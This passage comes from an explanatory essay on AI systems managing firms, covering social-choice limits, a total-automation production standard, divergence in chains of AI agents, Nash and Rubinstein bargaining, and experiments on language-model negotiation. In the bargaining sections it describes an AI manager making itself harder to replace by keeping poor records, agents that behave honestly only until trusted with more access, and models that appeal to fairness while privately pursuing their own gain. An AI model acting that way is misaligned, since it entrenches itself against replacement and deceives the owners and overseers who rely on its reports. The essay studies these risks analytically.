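An owner could reply that an AI manager should not weigh society's interests at all. Under what Korinek and Balwit call direct alignment, the manager should follow its operator. If the firm's owner has a β of 0.6, a manager that invests as if it were 0.95 has failed, even if future generations benefit. By the same standard, Foster and Rawski's profit-trained model failed when it gave weight to employees.

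Under social alignment, Korinek and Balwit count even people whom the manager affects only through market prices, such as workers whose wages fall when AI reduces the demand for labour. That would include the workers in Pinter's model at whose expense a common controller earns higher profits. The manager may still replace workers, but it must balance the benefits and harm as society would choose.

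The difficulty is that society may not have chosen anything. Suppose three groups of equal size disagree about whether a surplus should go to dividends, wages or investment:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | Dividends | Investment | Wages |
| Older workers | Wages | Dividends | Investment |
| Younger workers | Investment | Wages | Dividends |

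If a majority prefers dividends to investment, a majority prefers investment to wages, and a majority prefers wages to dividends, then whichever one an AI manager chooses, a majority will prefer another. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785. Korinek and Balwit also cite Kenneth Arrow's later proof that no general method of combining people's preferences avoids such problems, except letting one person decide everything.

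One proposal is to require an AI only to respect the rankings on which people broadly agree, even if those leave many questions open. Such a system is called socially aligned. In the saving example, people could agree to rule out saving 60 per cent, because every generation would consume less than at 24 per cent, but they would not all agree on whether 24 or 38 per cent is better. Rights such as a minimum wage or notice before dismissal similarly limit what an AI manager may do to workers without determining how it spends the rest of the firm's money.

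This approach offers little guidance on the questions that divide people most, but it does imply that an AI manager should not settle them on its own. Korinek and Balwit warn that someone who tries to serve society but misunderstands its preferences, or fails to notice when they change, becomes a dictator. AI managers that raised saving to 38 per cent across an economy could fit that description even if they acted in good faith. Smaller groups agree more easily, but a firm's owners and staff could agree on a plan that harms everyone else. A manager with Llama's large weights on shareholders and employees would tend to favour such a plan.

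*Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* (McAllester, 2026) proposes a standard that does not need a vote. It imagines an economy in which AI does all the work, including management, and the goal is to maximise what people consume, weighted by market prices. People in effect vote for products by buying them.

The standard is attractive in practice because AI managers that each sought profit could in principle reach the same result as a central planner. Production meets the standard, at least locally, when no small change would increase the value of consumption at current prices. McAllester uses a theorem from the Soviet economist Leonid Kantorovich to show that this is true exactly when goods that consumers never buy, such as factory machines, can be priced so that every process in use breaks even and no unused process would make a profit. The theorem does not establish how the economy would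 reach that result.

A hypothetical economy with ten people and 100 units of land illustrates what the standard does for people without income. Automated farms and factories can turn each unit of land into one meal or one luxury. Meals and luxuries both sell for 1.

| | One person has all the income | Everyone has an equal income |
|---|---:|---:|
| Income | 100 for one, 0 for nine | 10 each |
| Meals produced | 10 | 80 |
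| Luxuries produced | 90 | 20 |
| Consumption weighted by price | 100 | 100 |
| Consumption of the worst-off person | 0 | 10 |

Every process breaks even in both economies, and both get the same score. AI managers that followed the standard perfectly would have no reason to prefer the second economy, even though nine people starve in the first. A Rawlsian manager would prefer the second, because its worst-off person has 10 rather than 0. The problem is serious in a fully automated economy because nobody earns a wage, so everyone without property, benefits or help from others is in the same position as the nine.

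McAllester acknowledges that the rich have more votes and that the needs of the poor are more pressing. He suggests that purchases would better reflect what people value if everyone had the same basic income, then sets fairness aside to concentrate on production. But the standard cannot determine how large the basic income should be or who should pay for it. People must first decide that through politics or negotiation, and their decision largely settles whose welfare counts. Even with equal incomes, some people would need more than others. McAllester mentions differences in health as a further difficulty, and a person with an income of 10 cannot buy medicine that costs 12.

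An AI can also influence what people buy. One of Korinek and Balwit's examples of harm is a system that tricks consumers into buying things, and under McAllester's standard those sales could count as a success. People not yet born cannot buy anything, so they would depend on how much today's buyers chose to save for them. If those buyers have a β of 0.6, the economy saves 24 per cent.

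## Bargaining between AI principals and AI managers

An AI manager may take its instructions from an AI principal, another AI system that sets its tasks and judges its results. In Project Vend, Seymour Cash was the AI principal for Claudius. The human owner at the top of such a chain learns what happens at the bottom mainly from the systems in between. Each system may have its own aims, and one that is hard to replace may be able to bargain over its instructions.

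### What an AI principal can see

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* describes the usual design, in which a supervising AI splits a job into parts, hands each part to another AI and combines the answers. The supervisor sees those answers but little of the work behind them.

An AI supervisor has more time than a person to check work, but its context window limits how much text it can take in at once. If ten agents each fill a window of the same size, their combined work will not fit in the supervisor's. It could read the work in pieces, but language models tend to lose information in long texts, and a supervisor that read everything would gain little from delegating. Another model's goals are also as opaque to an AI supervisor as to a human one.

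According to *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a position paper with no new experiments, most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but this is likely to change once they act for many different people and for other agents with unknown objectives. Checking finished work might expose an agent that is cheating now, but it cannot expose one that works honestly only until its supervisor trusts it with more access. How often agents do this is unknown.

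Even a chain of loyal AIs can start from the wrong instructions. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, distinguish what people fail to express from what the AI misunderstands. They compare selling a house, where the owner mostly weighs price against speed, with buying one, where dozens of things matter, from the commute to the local schools. Similarly, an owner would find it much harder to tell an AI principal how to run a warehouse well than how to sell it, and each AI that restates the instructions for running it may lose a little more of what the owner meant.

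### How divergences add up or cancel

Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, defines the divergence at each link of a chain. Let W be the value of a plan to the owner, and let U₁, U₂ and U₃ be its value to three AI systems, from the top of the chain to the bottom. The divergences are

U₁ − W, U₂ − U₁ and U₃ − U₂.

They add up to U₃ − W, because the middle terms cancel. The sum makes sense only if all the values are on the same scale.

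Suppose a firm can either repair its delivery vans or buy new ones. These figures are invented:

| Value to | Repair | Buy new | Preference for repair |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Owner | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| AI principal | 51 | 48 | 3 |
| AI manager | 52 | 51 | 1 |
| Purchasing agent | 52 | 53 | −1 |

Each AI's bias towards new vans is only 2 greater than that of whoever is above it. The AI principal and the AI manager would still choose repairs, as the owner would, but the purchasing agent makes the decision. Its bias is 6, so it buys new vans and the owner loses 5.

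Perrier also shows that this loss cannot exceed the last agent's total divergence on the plan it picks minus its total divergence on the plan the owner likes best. Here the limit is 8 − 2 = 6.

Divergences can also cancel. Suppose the AI principal and the AI manager each lean 3 towards new vans, and the purchasing agent leans 3 towards repairs. The total is 3, so the owner gets the repairs. If the developer retrained the purchasing agent to copy the manager's valuations exactly, the total would rise to 6 and the firm would buy new vans. Correcting one system can therefore make the chain's decisions worse, so an owner needs to test those final decisions as well as each system.

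Some losses accumulate and cannot cancel out. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* models a chain in which every agent loses a share ε of the value that reaches it, so k agents together lose 1 − (1 − ε)^k. If ε is 0.03, a figure that is assumed rather than measured, five agents lose 14.1 per cent and ten lose 26.3 per cent. Losses from misunderstood instructions may well accumulate like this, while the effects of differences in goals can add up or cancel out.

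*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) describes a safeguard under which an agent that delegates a task may not give the next agent more authority than it has itself. This would stop the purchasing agent from spending more than the manager could, but it would not have changed the choice of vans if both plans fitted the budget.

### Dividing a surplus

An AI principal needs to bargain with an AI manager that controls something valuable, such as computing capacity or knowledge of the firm that a replacement would take months to acquire. A principal with full control would not need to bargain. The outcome of bargaining depends on the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they fail to agree.

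In 1950 John Nash proposed a solution to the bargaining problem in which the parties choose the agreement that maximises the product of their gains over their disagreement payoffs. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), an experiment in which language models haggle over a sale, uses the simple case where neither side gets anything without a deal. The Nash price is then halfway between the most the buyer would pay and the least the seller would accept.

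For illustration, take a firm with a surplus of 100 after it has paid market wages. The AI principal values only reinvestment, and the AI manager values only extra pay for the staff. If talks fail, the AI principal can bring in another manager after a costly delay and still get reinvestment worth 20. The AI manager can still provide extra pay worth 10 from a budget it already controls. If r goes to reinvestment and p to extra pay, Nash's solution maximises

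(r − 20) × (p − 10), where r + p = 100.

The two gains always add up to 70, and their product is largest when they are equal, at 35 each. Reinvestment therefore gets 20 + 35 = 55, and extra pay gets 10 + 35 = 45. The table also shows what happens if the manager has a better alternative or a different goal, or if the workers join the talks.

| Situation | Disagreement payoffs | Reinvestment | Manager's own project | Extra pay |
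|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Manager wants extra pay | 20 and 10 | 55 | 0 | 45 |
| Same manager, better alternative | 20 and 30 | 45 | 0 | 55 |
| Manager wants its own project | 20 and 10 | 55 | 45 | 0 |
| Same, with workers as a third party | 20, 10 and 10 | 40 | 30 | 30 |

A better alternative raises the manager's share by 10 without making the firm more productive. A manager could improve its position by making itself harder to replace, for example by keeping poor records, and it would gain as long as this cost it less than 10.

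If the manager wants its own project, the AI principal still gets 55 and might not notice the difference, but the workers get only their market wages. If the workers join the talks, they get 30, because each of the three parties gets its disagreement payoff plus a third of the remaining 60. That is less than the 45 they got when the manager wanted to raise their pay, but the developer could change that manager's goals in its next update. If the manager in the three-way talks also wanted extra pay for the workers, Nash's formula would count that aim twice and the workers would get about 57.

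Nash's solution does not depend on how strongly either party values its gains. If the manager valued every unit of pay twice as much, its gain from every deal would double, but the split would stay the same. A rule that maximised total value would instead give the manager the whole surplus as extra pay.

The owner takes no part in these talks, and an owner who wanted dividends would get none in any of the four cases. Other firms are also absent, although the agreement could hurt them by making a common loss more likely. If one provider controlled both AI systems, like the common controller in Pinter's model, the systems might not bargain against each other.

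There seems to be no published model of this exact bargain, between an AI principal that favours growth and an AI manager that favours workers. The figures show how Nash's formula works and are not predictions of what real systems would agree to.

### Patience as bargaining power

Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model describes the bargaining process, which Nash's formula leaves out. Two parties take turns proposing how to divide a sum of 1, and each rejection makes the eventual agreement worth less to both. A party with a discount factor of 0.90 values a share in the next round at 90 per cent of the same share now.

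Let x be what party 1 keeps when it proposes and z what party 2 keeps when it proposes. Each offers the other just enough to make waiting pointless:

1 − x = δ₂z and 1 − z = δ₁x.

Here δ₁ and δ₂ are the two discount factors. Solving for x gives the formula in *Information Bargaining* (2025):

x = (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂).

If an AI principal has a discount factor of 0.99 and the manager has one of 0.90, the principal gets about 92 per cent (0.10/0.109) when it moves first and about 91 per cent when the manager does. They agree immediately in both cases, because each can calculate what it would get by waiting.

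The AI principal keeps its advantage even though AI systems can exchange offers in seconds. If the rounds become very short while each party's impatience per hour stays the same, the principal's share settles at about 91 per cent, regardless of who makes the first offer.

An AI principal might favour reinvestment because it gives more weight to future people than the manager does. If it were also patient in negotiations, it would be better able to secure that reinvestment. A manager that had to pay for computing while it waited, as Soltes and Jung's vending agents did, would be under pressure to settle.

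### When private information prevents a deal

Rubinstein's parties know everything relevant about each other. Now suppose that an AI principal values an extra task at 60, but only the AI manager knows how much the task would cost it. The cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The AI principal makes a single offer, p, and the manager accepts if its cost is lower. The AI principal therefore expects to gain

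(60 − p) × p/100,

which is largest when p is 30. The task is worth doing whenever it costs less than 60, so half of the worthwhile deals fail. A higher offer would rescue some of them, but the AI principal would pay more for tasks it could have had for less.

Better bargaining procedures can reduce this loss but cannot always remove it. In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when both sides have private values, no procedure can guarantee every worthwhile deal while also keeping participation voluntary, making honesty in each side's interest, and using no outside money. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) uses this theorem as context for its finding that even the strongest models leave some gains unrealised.

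If the value and the cost are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, the best possible procedure completes only deals in which the value exceeds the cost by at least 25. These make up 56 per cent of worthwhile deals and provide 84 per cent of the possible gains.

The theorem applies when the parties cannot be sure that a worthwhile deal exists. If every possible value were higher than every possible cost, a fixed price in between would always work. Shahidi and colleagues expect AI agents to make it much cheaper to find out what people want and to enforce agreements, which could make elaborate bargaining procedures practical. Cheaper communication would not by itself give the parties a reason to be honest. A reliable meter of the manager's true costs would help more, because those costs would no longer be private information.

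### Different ideas of a fair split

Two parties can know everything about each other and still fail to agree because they have different ideas of fairness. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, study this problem in AI systems that separate principals train and that meet only after deployment. In one game, two systems each choose B or S, and both get nothing if their choices differ. They have three reasonable ways to cooperate:

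| Agreement | Party 1 | Party 2 | Total | Smaller payoff | Product |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Both choose B | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Both choose S | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Toss a coin between them | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

A system that maximises the total payoff chooses B, and one that maximises the worse-off party's payoff chooses S. If one system follows the first rule and its partner follows the second, both get nothing. Nash's rule favours the coin toss because it gives the largest product of the two payoffs. Stastny and colleagues compare four such rules on five desirable properties, and none has all five.

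Stastny and colleagues tested this by training systems separately and then pairing them. In games with one obvious way to cooperate, the pairs typically cooperated. In bargaining games, they did slightly worse if they used the same standard of fairness and much worse if they did not.

In one of the bargaining games, two systems collected coins. A score of 0 meant that cooperation had failed, and 1 meant the best possible result under at least one idea of fairness. When both systems maximised the total, they scored 0.82. When the second instead tried to avoid inequality, the score fell to 0.12. When the first tried to avoid inequality and the second maximised the total, the score was 0.92, probably because each system's principle then favoured the other system.

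The proposed remedy is a system that can follow more than one principle of fairness. Before punishing its partner for cheating, it checks whether the partner is just following a different principle. When the second player could follow either principle, the score rose from 0.12 to 0.69. But a stubborn partner, which accepts only the principle it prefers, can exploit this flexibility. Each principal therefore has a reason to deploy a stubborn system, although two stubborn systems with different principles will fail to agree.

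In the surplus example, an AI principal might insist on the 55 it gets under Nash's rule, while the AI manager insists on an equal share of 50. Their demands add up to 105, but only 100 is available, so no deal is possible. Because of a disagreement over 5, they fall back to 20 and 10 and lose a combined 70. The systems in the 2021 experiments were small networks that had access to each other's rewards. Modern language models can discuss a dispute, which might help them find a compromise.

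### How language models bargain

Bergemann and colleagues ran 15,000 negotiations among five leading models. Each buyer had a secret maximum price, and each seller had a secret minimum. One model opened with an aggressive offer, conceded gradually, and won the largest share of the gains while completing the most deals. As a buyer, a cautious model that conceded quickly got the smallest share and completed the fewest deals. Gradual concessions let a negotiator learn what the other side will accept before offering more.

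Training two smaller models on example negotiations roughly doubled their share of the gains but reduced the number of deals. Further training with rewards restored the number of deals but lost some of the gains. The reward treated sensibly refusing a deal the same as accepting a losing one, so the models learned to agree too readily. An AI manager trained this way might accept bad terms even if it had no objectives of its own.

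Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and its supplier bargained over quantity and payment for up to ten rounds, and only the buyer knew the demand for the product. In the main trials, the models reached agreement 98.9 per cent of the time and achieved 95.4 per cent of the possible gains. They took about three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in theory. The extra rounds would matter little if each took seconds, but could be expensive if a person had to approve every offer.

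The weakest group of models accepted loss-making contracts in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, despite instructions to refuse them. The strongest group never did so in the main trials. A simple program that calculated each side's profit before signing could catch these mistakes.

Liang and Xu told both parties each other's discount factors. Patience helped, but less than in theory:

| Buyer's discount factor | Seller's discount factor | Buyer's share in theory | Buyer's share in the trials |
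|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 91% | 71% |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 13% | 40% |

Patience affected the split far more than the models' ability, the level of demand or who made the first offer. Even so, these four factors together explained only about 15 per cent of the variation in the buyer's share.

The split also varied by developer. When the same model played both sides, buyers averaged 40 per cent of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's. When leading models from different developers bargained with each other, Google's Gemini 3 Pro kept 67 per cent as a buyer and 48 per cent as a seller, while Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept 27 per cent as a seller. A firm that buys its AI principal and its AI manager from different developers may therefore unintentionally influence how they divide a surplus. Liang and Xu expect the exact rankings to change with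 new models.

Among OpenAI's models, greater ability did help. GPT-5.2 gave up 35 per cent of the gains when selling to the weaker GPT-5-mini, which gave up 52 per cent when selling to GPT-5.2. Liang and Xu also describe Project Deal, in which Anthropic's employees let Claude agents trade their real belongings, and the more capable agents bought for less and sold for more.

The models' statements about fairness were an unreliable guide to their aims. According to an AI classifier, some models appealed to fairness in their messages while their private reasoning focused on their own gain. An AI manager that asked for more money to pay its staff might likewise intend to spend it elsewhere.

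The models in Liang and Xu's trials got nothing if talks failed, so the results do not show how they would respond to a better alternative, such as the one that gave the manager 55 in the surplus example. The models also bargained only for profit, with no workers' interests at stake.

A principal can change its agent's instructions to make the agent more or less patient than the principal. When the true discount factor was 0.7, seven of the nine models earned the most as sellers if their instructions exaggerated patience by giving the factor as 0.9. But when the true factor was 0.9, five of the nine did better as buyers with a lower figure in their instructions.

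Liang and Xu changed one side's instructions at a time and left for later work the case where both sides adjust theirs. In a chain of AI systems, the AI principal might both write the AI manager's instructions and bargain with it. The principal could then weaken the manager's position before the talks began by telling it to settle quickly, provided the manager followed that instruction even when it conflicted with its private objective.
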